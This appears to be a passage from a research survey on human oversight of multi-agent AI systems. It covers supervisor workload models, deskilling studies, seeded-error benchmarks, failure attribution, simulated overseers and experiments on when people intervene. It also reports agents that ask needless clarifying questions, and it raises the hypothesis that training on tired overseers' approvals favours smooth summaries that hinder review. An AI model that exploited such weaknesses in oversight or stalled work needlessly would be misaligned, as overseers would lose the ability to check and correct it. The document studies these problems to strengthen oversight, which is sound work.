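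These figures all assume that requests arrive independently and at random, that the supervisor does nothing else, and that agents keep raising requests at the same rate while earlier ones are pending. The first assumption is optimistic for a team, because one faulty plan can make several agents ask at once. The third is often wrong, because an agent usually stops at an approval prompt. If every agent stops until it is answered, a busy supervisor receives fewer new requests and the queue cannot grow without limit. The table compares agents that keep raising requests with agents that stop, again with averages of 10.5 and 1.5 minutes.

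| Agents | Request to answer if agents keep asking | Request to answer if agents stop | Average number of agents stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 min | 2.2 min | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6 min | 3.0 min | 1.3 |
| 7 | 12 min | 3.5 min | 1.7 |
| 8 | No steady state | 4.1 min | 2.3 |
| 12 | No steady state | 8.0 min | 5.2 |

A supervisor can manage eight agents that stop and wait for answers, but on average more than two of them are idle. Going from eight agents to twelve adds only about one working agent, and no more than seven can be working on average, however many the supervisor starts. This kind of overload is better for security because a stopped agent does nothing until it gets an answer. It may still tempt the supervisor to approve requests quickly, since stopped agents are easier to see than missed faults.

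*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can answer their questions. While its question is pending, an agent can do work that does not depend on the answer, search old records for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds it. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, so that the person answers while it works. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions together, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. The paper's rule, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average over 864 simulated cases. Its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask, and it also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents did purchasing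 tasks in Codex. Each agent had its own task, so the agents were not a team, and the model assumes that the person's answers are always right.

That last assumption is doubtful when the queue is long, because a supervisor can shorten a queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is the rational response because each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it. The reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk items through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. But some of the errors that get through come back as repair work for the same person. Suppose the supervisor of six agents cuts the average review from 1.5 minutes to 1 and therefore misses one more error in every ten requests. If each missed error takes ten minutes to repair, the average request now takes 2 minutes, so 30 requests fill the whole hour, and checking less has increased the supervisor's workload.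 The model is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment with reviewers.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for building oversight into agent software, draws two conclusions from the same kind of model. The rule for when agents escalate determines how many requests arrive, so whoever writes it needs to know how many people will answer. And if the average wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, the escalation comes too late. A second supervisor helps more than one might expect. Two people who share the requests of twelve agents would answer in about 3.4 minutes on average, compared with 6 minutes for one person with six agents (if the agents keep asking). But each would have to keep up with the work of all twelve agents, which would lengthen the 1.5 minutes.

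### When nobody notices the request

A queue also assumes that the supervisor knows who is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that this was the main thing going wrong. They added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A drone's waiting time includes time in the queue for the operator's attention and time when it has a problem the operator has not noticed. In one study, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on attack missions in two half-hour sessions, one busier than the other. On average, drones waited 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting in the less busy session and 72 percent in the busier one.

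Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was 36 percent even for a version in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is supervision on the loop. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and a dashboard that tells supervisors where to look could cause the same problem. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalizing.

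If requests from agents went unnoticed for 2 minutes on average, the fan-out in the running example would be 10.5/(1.5 + 2) + 1 = 4, half the original figure of 8. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With 5 requests an hour from each agent at 1.5 minutes per request, five agents keep the supervisor busy 63 percent of the time and six agents 75 percent. On these numbers, supervisors should plan for about five agents.

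### How many agents people supervise now

Measurements with language-model agents are recent and few. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers who run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. One developer sometimes handed small, isolated issues to 20 agents in the cloud, but none of the others had run more than eight at once. The agents worked separately rather than as a team.

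The interviews match the drone experiment in that developers most consistently missed the signals that needed an immediate response, which were questions and errors. They would return to a window and find an agent stuck on an unanswered question.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans the work, summarizes what each agent is doing and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects, one with the dashboard and one without, for 20 minutes each. With the dashboard, they ran 3.25 agents at the busiest moment instead of 2.31, and completed 5.7 of 6 tasks instead of 4.2. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Because they did not have to review or merge the code, the experiment measured how many agents they could keep running, as the robot races did, but not how many they could check.

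The number is probably lower for checking, partly because agents choose their own methods. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) notes that Sheridan's standard framework for human supervision of machines was based largely on systems that carried out goals or instructions a person had specified. Coding agents have more freedom to decide how to do a task. A drone operator knows what a good route looks like, but a developer may first have to understand an approach they would never have taken. In a team, the lead agent may reduce requests to the person by answering some questions itself. But a fault that the person misses can then spread to agents that never asked anything, and neither fan-out nor the queue formula measures that effect.

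### What automation takes away from its supervisors

The discussion so far has assumed that a supervisor performs as well after five hours as after five minutes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument against this assumption. In the industrial plants and aircraft cockpits it describes, designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The irony is that automation removes what people need to do either job.

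Taking over from an automated system requires practice, knowledge of how the process behaves, and a current picture of what is going on. Someone who has only watched for a long time may effectively be inexperienced, yet has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. People learn how the process behaves by working with it, and forget if they don't. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the state of the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no such time. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have.

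Citing Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, which makes checking each decision as it happens what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

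The argument about practice applies to agents almost unchanged. A supervisor who no longer compiles rent figures may lose the feel for what a plausible rise is, and so may not notice that 18 percent is odd. The half-hour limit applies less directly, because finding a rare fault in the constant stream of text that agents produce is a different task from watching a still display. However, an experiment with a coding agent, covered below with the evidence on dangerous actions, did find that detection fell over a session. The "impossible task" is a real problem for anyone trying to follow five agents live, but much less of one for someone checking results, who can open the official table and compare two numbers without working as fast as the researcher.

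*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three other fields where people depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

### Does skill really fade?

Bainbridge argued mostly from experience with industrial plants. Some of the best recent data on loss of skill come from medicine, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they should find fewer growths when the system is off.

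*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that had directly measured whether doctors get worse at working without AI after they start using it. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers had done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a large drop for three months. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the drop.

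A newer trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
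| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the system was removed than before. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the system, but they showed no lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients.

I find the Norwegian trial somewhat more convincing, because the researchers planned it in advance and

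 followed the same doctors throughout. It still leaves room for some loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the removal were somewhere between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher than before, while the Polish study put the fall at 31 percent, with a range of 11 to 47 percent. The system also gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to lean on it.

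Neither study involved agents. The doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves, so they lost much less practice than someone who hands a whole task to agents. Supervisors of agents may therefore face a greater risk, but this is an inference, and these data cannot show how large the risk is.

### The case that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues combine these lines of research in their August 2026 position paper. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of agents weakens the abilities oversight requires.

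They argue that the user of an agent must pursue their own goal while also judging each step as an expert, foreseeing side effects and keeping track of the plan, all while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People under this load fall back on quick judgments. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each quick approval is also a missed chance to practice, so people have less skill to draw on for the next judgment.

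Language-model agents add a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of the system. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training may favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval counts as success but no longer depends on scrutiny.

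The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. Studies of developers and developers' own reports support the claim that they take shortcuts with agents. The evidence for lost ability comes mostly from other settings, including medicine and essay writing with chatbots. The paper contains no experiment that follows people who supervise agents and measures whether they get worse.

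It proposes three broad kinds of remedy. The first is deliberate friction, which makes people think before they approve. For instance, the supervisor of the rent report might have to write down the rise they expect before seeing the agents' figure, or say what evidence would change their mind. The second is changes to working conditions, including breaks, rotation between tasks, and giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approval. The third is regularly doing the underlying task without AI, to preserve skill. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion in 1983, that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift.

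By the earlier arithmetic, if friction adds half a minute to every 1.5-minute request, six agents that keep asking will fill the supervisor's whole hour. If it applies to only one request in ten, the average request takes just 3 seconds longer. Friction therefore makes sense for a few consequential actions, such as the publisher's upload, but could backfire as a general rule. Rotating supervisors too often could also backfire. If a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to build up a picture of the work, as Bainbridge's operators did, changing supervisors every half hour would leave each one at most 15 minutes to use it.

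Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in agents' output and treating a missed one as a sign that the overseer needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if planted errors are rare and overseers know about them, since a few are enough to measure attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff.

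The paper answers three objections, one of which is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. It replies that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the people giving the preferences are worn down.

Another objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but that does not show that people will fail to adapt, and the Norwegian trial is a reason to take the objection seriously.

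The last objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are part of the answer, but note that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely, and that no interface can replace rest for a tired person. The dashboard experiment is consistent with their view, since developers ran more agents without feeling more in control, but it lasted only 20 minutes per condition and their claim is about months. A real test would follow the same supervisors over that time, plant errors to measure how many they catch, and compare supervisors who regularly do the work themselves with those who don't.

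## Benchmarks and simulated overseers: how the value of intervention is measured

To find out how many faults a supervisor misses, researchers need to know where the faults are, so they usually insert some on purpose. These are called seeded errors. In a hypothetical example, an agent team writes 200 rent reports for different cities, experimenters seed an error in 20 of them, and one supervisor reviews them all.

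| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor approves | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reports | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound reports | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

The supervisor then tries to fix the rejected reports. They repair 9 of the 12 faulty ones and spoil 1 of the 9 sound ones by changing a correct figure.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | Share of faulty reports that the supervisor rejects | 12/20 = 60% |
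| False-alarm rate | Share of sound reports that the supervisor rejects | 9/180 = 5% |
| Repair success | Share of caught faults that the supervisor really fixes | 9/12 = 75% |
| Delay | Time a report waits for review and repair | 40 minutes on average |
| Reviewer time | Hours of human work | 200 × 3 minutes = 10 hours |
| Workload | How demanding the supervisor finds the work | Rating on a questionnaire |
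| Remaining harm | Loss from faults still there at the end | 8 missed + 3 badly repaired + 1 spoiled = 12 faulty reports |

These measures cover effective oversight (whether results improve), not perceived oversight (whether people feel in control) or behavioral oversight (whether they step in).

Although the supervisor detected 60 percent of the faulty reports, their number fell only from 20 to 12, and each fault removed took 75 minutes of review. The results also depend on how many errors are seeded. Here, 12 of the 21 rejections were justified. If only 2 reports in 200 were faulty, the same supervisor would on average reject about 1 faulty report and 10 sound ones, and might soon stop trusting their own suspicions. An experiment with many seeded errors can therefore make review look easier than it is in ordinary work.

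### What to compare the result with

After the review, 188 of the 200 reports are right, a success rate of 94 percent. That figure alone doesn't show whether the supervisor helped, because the same agents might reach 94 percent unaided on an easier set of cities. The first comparison is with the agents working alone on the same tasks, where their success rate is 90 percent.

The second comparison is with the person alone. If the supervisor would get 97 percent of the reports right by compiling them without agents, adding the agents saves time but lowers accuracy. This is a realistic possibility. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

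A third comparison is with an automated reviewer, a separate model that checks the work in the person's place. If the model catches 10 of the 20 seeded errors for a few cents, a supervisor is worth paying only for the errors that the supervisor catches and the model misses.

All these comparisons need a definition of success, and the choice of definition can change the result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in τ-bench, a test for a single customer-service agent. A program scores each conversation by checking whether the database ends up in the expected state. The participants rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. An intervention could easily improve the program's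 scores without improving people's ratings, or the reverse.

### READY: how much review a fixed reliability takes

An organization can set the reliability it needs and measure how much human review it takes to reach that level, rather than measuring how much a reviewer improves the results. Chatrath and colleagues developed an evaluation method called READY to do this. They tested it on single agents, not teams, doing retrospective clinical audits. The agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, that data are missing, or that the case is medically ambiguous, and states how confident it is.

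The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases without any human involvement and stored the answers. They then considered a simple rule for each system, which accepts an answer if the stated confidence is above some threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The reliability of the agent and the person together is

*R* = *c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*h*.

Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of accepted cases that the agent gets right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. Raising the threshold sends more cases to the person. If the agent's confidence is informative, it also raises *a*, because the answers it moves to review are more likely to be wrong than those still accepted.

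The researchers used half of the cases to choose the threshold. For a target reliability of 76 percent, they took the threshold that required the least review while reaching an estimated 81 percent, a five-point margin to allow for chance. They then applied it unchanged to the other half. A system qualified only if the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76 percent, which is stricter than requiring the estimate itself to reach 76 percent. With 10.9 percent of cases reviewed, GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2 percent, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5 percent.

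Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5 percent. To qualify at 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases (147 of 375), while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 percent (111 of 375).

The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula, about 84 percent of the Sonnet 5 answers that skipped review were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4, even though fewer Sonnet 5 cases went to review. If the researchers had picked cases at random, both systems would have needed about 48 percent of cases reviewed to reach the 81 percent accuracy used to choose the threshold. Using confidence to pick cases therefore saved a good deal of human work for Sonnet 5 and much less for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation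 with how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because a system that states only a few distinct confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds, and may have to send more cases to review than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax M3, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

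A bigger limitation is that no person reviewed the cases. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of them right, then repeated the calculation with other accuracy rates.

| Assumed success of human review | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
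| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between the two systems almost disappears with perfect reviewers and becomes very large with weaker ones. The study's best-known result therefore depends heavily on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured. The assumed 90 percent may also be too high. The supervisor in the first table fixed 9 in 20 faulty reports and spoiled almost none of the sound ones. If half the cases sent for review were wrong, a reviewer who performed like that would get about 72 percent right. A clinician who redid each audit from the record might do much better, but would take longer.

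The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9 percent of all runs, the agent's process had a disqualifying defect, sometimes even though the answer was correct. Counting those runs as failures raised the review needed to 41.6 percent for Sonnet 5 and 46.9 percent for GPT-5.4, and roughly halved the gap between them.

The formula applies equally well to a team, but the confidence signal may not. In the rent report, the lead agent would probably state high confidence in the 18 percent rise, since every test had passed. A team's trace might offer better signals, such as a figure with no recorded source. Interventions during the work are also harder to test. Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same stored answers because review happened after the agent had finished. If a supervisor corrects a handoff, the later agents do something different,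 so each rule for stepping in needs new runs. The method allows for such interventions, but the researchers have not yet tried them.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to correct it in the right place. If the supervisor of the rent report tells the coder to check its formula, the coder will find nothing wrong and report 18 percent again. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the source of a fault, a task they call failure attribution. A program reads the trace of a failed run and names the agent and step at fault. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because one agent may act many times in a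 run.

The first large test was the Who&When dataset, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains failed runs from 127 agent teams, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best of three methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, so a supervisor who followed it would have questioned the wrong agent almost half the time. It named the right step in 14.2 percent of cases. A random guess at the step would be right 10 percent of the time in a run of 10 steps, and some of the methods did worse than chance.

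The later *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) replaced the language model that reasons over the whole trace with a much lighter program that gives each step an error score. On Who&When, it found the faulty step more often than the methods based on language models and took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. A supervisor could therefore get a suggestion about where to look soon after a run fails.

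Part of the difficulty is that researchers define the step at fault differently. *A Mechanistic Study* uses the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the rent report, that is the researcher's miscopied figure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses any step whose correction would have changed the outcome, so a run may have several. The tester's check might also count under this definition, since the tester could have compared the figure with the official table. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. In the rent report, that might be the publisher's upload, because until then any agent could still have opened the table. *ASCon* (2026) allows a failure to have several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps.

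The best definition depends on the supervisor's goal. A supervisor who is repairing the report needs to find the researcher's error, because everything after it has to be redone. If the goal is to decide where to put an approval prompt, the supervisor may care more about the last step at which the failure was still avoidable.

A program that scores well against one set of labels could therefore still direct a correction to the wrong step. In their study of failed team runs, Wang and colleagues found that in 37 of 88 runs, the error entered before the step that Who&When labels as decisive. A language model did the tracing, and the labels are not necessarily wrong, since the step where an error enters need not be the decisive one. But a supervisor who corrected only the labeled step in those 37 runs might have left the original false belief in place. These accuracy scores also don't measure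 whether supervisors repair a run faster when they receive the program's answer.

### When a language model plays the human

Testing every possible intervention point with real supervisors would be slow and expensive, so many researchers let a language model play the human's part. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) used both simulated and real people, so the two can be compared. One agent and one person share a workspace, where they plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyze a table of data. Either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn.

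In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the person. It receives information the agent doesn't have, such as a budget limit or the headings the section should contain. At each point it chooses to answer a question, give feedback, work on the task itself, do nothing or finish.

The results with simulated people show the risk of relying on one measure. On travel planning, a GPT-4o agent's plans had an average quality of 0.59 out of 1 when it worked alone and 0.67 when a more elaborate version of it worked with the simulated person. But those averages cover only finished plans, and the share of plans finished within the step limit fell from 87 to 74 percent. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working with the simulated person still raises the average after the same correction.

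In the version with real people, 99 participants completed 150 tasks with the GPT-4o agent. They preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone in 86 percent of travel plans, 74 percent of data analyses and 66 percent of related-work sections. Participants were rating work they had helped produce, which probably favored the joint result. The agent working alone had only the initial request, so part of the gain must come from people saying what they wanted rather than from catching errors. No one did the tasks without an agent, so the study cannot show whether the pair did better than the person would have alone.

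A simulated person can be hard to tell from a real one and still lead to different test results. When annotators compared pairs of sessions and thought they could identify the simulated one, they were right 56.9 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance. The types of error were also similar in the two versions. But every task with a real person ended in a finished result, while many with the simulated one did not, because real participants made sure that the work got done.

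Larger comparisons in customer service found the same problem. In the τ-bench study, the agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues explain that simulated customers state everything the agent needs at once, stay polite and rarely push back. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and a small attempt to fix the behavior with revised instructions made the simulated customers less like real ones overall.

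*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the error.

These were customers of a single agent, not supervisors of a team, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply to oversight. The direction of the results is still worrying, because an overseer's job is to push back. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in the customer's place, its overall scores were higher than people's by 18 percent of the scale. An equally lenient simulated supervisor would approve too much.

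### Interventions as labels

A record of when an overseer intervened can also help find the cause of a failure. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied a single agent that wastes its supervisor's time by asking unnecessary questions. In a typical case, the user tells the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. Most of the models in the study asked such questions on more than 80 percent of clear requests.

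The overseer was a fixed rule that had access to the right answer and marked each unnecessary question as an intervention. To check the rule, the researchers asked people to judge 60 episodes. An independent annotator agreed with the rule at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score corrects for chance. In a separate blind check of 60 episodes, the same annotator's kappa was 0.79 before three typing mistakes were corrected and 0.92 after. This is very good agreement, but the task had three items and a known answer. It does not show that a rule, or a language model acting as judge, could replace someone who has to decide whether an 18 percent rise in rents is plausible.

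The researchers then examined each model's internal activity at the moments the interventions had marked. In four of five model families, this activity already indicated that the request was clear, but the model asked for clarification anyway. Training those models to recognize ambiguity would have targeted an ability they already had, so the researchers instead altered the internal activity whenever a model was about to ask despite this signal.

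To measure the benefit, they calculated the overseer's burden:

*B* = (*W* + 2*I*) / *N*.

The overseer's burden is (*W* + 2*I*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of episodes, *W* the number the overseer watched and *I* the number of interventions. In one run with 200 episodes, the overseer watched 61 and intervened in 10, a burden of (61 + 20)/200 = 0.405. On the most closely studied model, the change to its internal activity cut interventions from 67 to 9 in the first of three trials and reduced the burden by 73 percent. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions raised interventions to 80.

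Burden is a useful measure for a supervisor with many agents, but it can mislead. It excludes failures that the overseer never watches, so an overseer who watched no episodes would have a burden of zero. For this reason, Zavattari and colleagues also count the failures in all episodes, which fell from 91 to 24 in the same trial. The formula also gives every intervention the same weight, although shipping the wrong draft is worse than asking one question too many. After the change, the agent acted on a few more requests that really were ambiguous (11 in about 100, up from 8).

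An intervention shows when something went wrong, but not necessarily what caused it. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents asked a question, received the answer and asked again in 45 to 67 percent of episodes. The surrounding program had not shown the model its previous question. Once it did, the problem disappeared in both models the researchers retested. Retraining the model on those interventions would have treated a software bug as a flaw in the model. Some failed team runs were mislabeled in a similar way, as an agent's error when the fault was in the program around it.

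### What a simulated overseer leaves out

A model or rule that plays the supervisor can review the two-hundredth report as readily as the first, whereas research on vigilance gives good reason to expect a tired person to do worse. It also isn't rushed by other requests or an upcoming meeting. Researchers can simulate some of these constraints. Zavattari and colleagues, for example, limited how many episodes their overseer watched. Researchers could also make a simulated supervisor miss more faults as a session goes on, but the result would then largely reflect the rate of decline they chose. READY's assumed 90 percent raises the same problem.

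Private knowledge is harder to simulate. The simulated person in *Collaborative Gym* knows things that the agent doesn't, but only because researchers wrote them down beforehand. The supervisor in the statistics office may remember that last year's table was revised in March, or that a colleague promised the tenants confidentiality. They might not think to mention either until they see something that conflicts with it. A test with a prepared list of facts can measure whether an agent asks for them, but not whether a person would notice when one becomes relevant.

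Simulated supervisors also bear no responsibility for the outcome. The human supervisor has to answer for the leaked addresses and may refuse to approve an upload they do not understand, or may approve it because the director is waiting. A simulated supervisor faces neither pressure, so it gives little evidence about either tendency. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may also miss the same errors they do, including some that an outsider would catch.

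Simulated overseers are still useful for trying out many designs cheaply and finding agents that ignore corrections even from a patient and attentive supervisor. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulations for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. For oversight, some of those human sessions would have to last for hours and contain few faults, because a short session full of seeded errors would miss much of the fatigue and boredom that simulations also miss.

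## Experiments on timing: does it matter at which stage a person steps in?

To test whether timing matters, researchers must let different people intervene at different stages while keeping the task and the agents the same. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the clearest experiment of this kind with real people, though it used a single agent. The experiments on agent teams are smaller, or use guidance that researchers already knew to be right.

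### Editing the plan or checking each step

He and colleagues had 248 people do six simulated everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

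There were four groups of 60 to 64 participants. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan before the agent started. Another saw each proposed action and could let it go ahead, give feedback or replace it. A third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for all six tasks together and for the three most informative ones.

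| Task | Weak point | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange | One step of the plan contains two transactions | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | None, the plan is sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | The plan is sound, but the agent often picks the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

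Over all six tasks, the groups did not differ significantly, but individual tasks showed opposite effects. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it carried out one transaction and dropped the other. People who joined only at the execution stage could not fix this, because the software did not let them add a step. People who could edit the plan could split the faulty step in two, although only about one in eight got the right outcome. In the trip task, the fault appeared only during execution, and editing the plan beforehand did not prevent it.

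In the alarm task, the agent's plan already had the top rating of 5, but after editing the average fell to 4.3 in the planning-only group and 4.8 in the group that did both. Sound plans for the flights and the trip also got worse. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Deleting a step also removed the details listed under it, which may explain part of the decline. The true decline was probably slightly larger, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

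This qualifies the earlier point that wrongly rejecting a plan does little harm. The agent can write another plan after a rejection, but if a person edits its plan badly, it follows the bad version. For example, the supervisor of the rent report might delete a comparison with the official table because it looked like a needless detail.

Taking part also did not make people better judges of the agent. After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. In the groups that could not edit, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each of the three flawed plans. Editing did not significantly improve this, and in every group people's trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Trust in the execution was accurate about 65 percent of the time, again with no significant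 difference between groups. People who took part in a stage were less confident about it, and taking part in both stages made the work more demanding.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. I would put less weight on this, because only the trip task showed a significant gain in correct outcomes. In the alarm and flight tasks, where the agent already did well alone, people who checked each step had slightly fewer correct outcomes, though the difference could be due to chance. About a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still went wrong in execution, which is a stronger reason to stay involved after planning.

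### Joint planning, taking over and approving in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, lets a person intervene at both of these stages. A lead agent directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The software treats the user as another member of the team, so the lead agent can assign steps to the user too.

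Before any work starts, the lead agent may ask a clarifying question. It then shows its plan as a list that the user can edit, and the agents wait until the user accepts it. If the lead agent later decides it needs a new plan, it asks again.

While the agents work, the user can pause them, take over the web browser in the same window, and then hand it back. A user might do this to correct a search or solve a CAPTCHA. The lead agent can also ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

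For approvals, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers an approval prompt, and scrolling never does. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a separate language model determines whether approval is needed. The publisher's upload in the rent example would therefore always require the supervisor's approval.

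Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of these interactions on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a language model playing the user. The team alone, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3 percent correctly. It answered 42.6 percent correctly with a simulated user running on a stronger model, and 51.9 percent with a simulated user that ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

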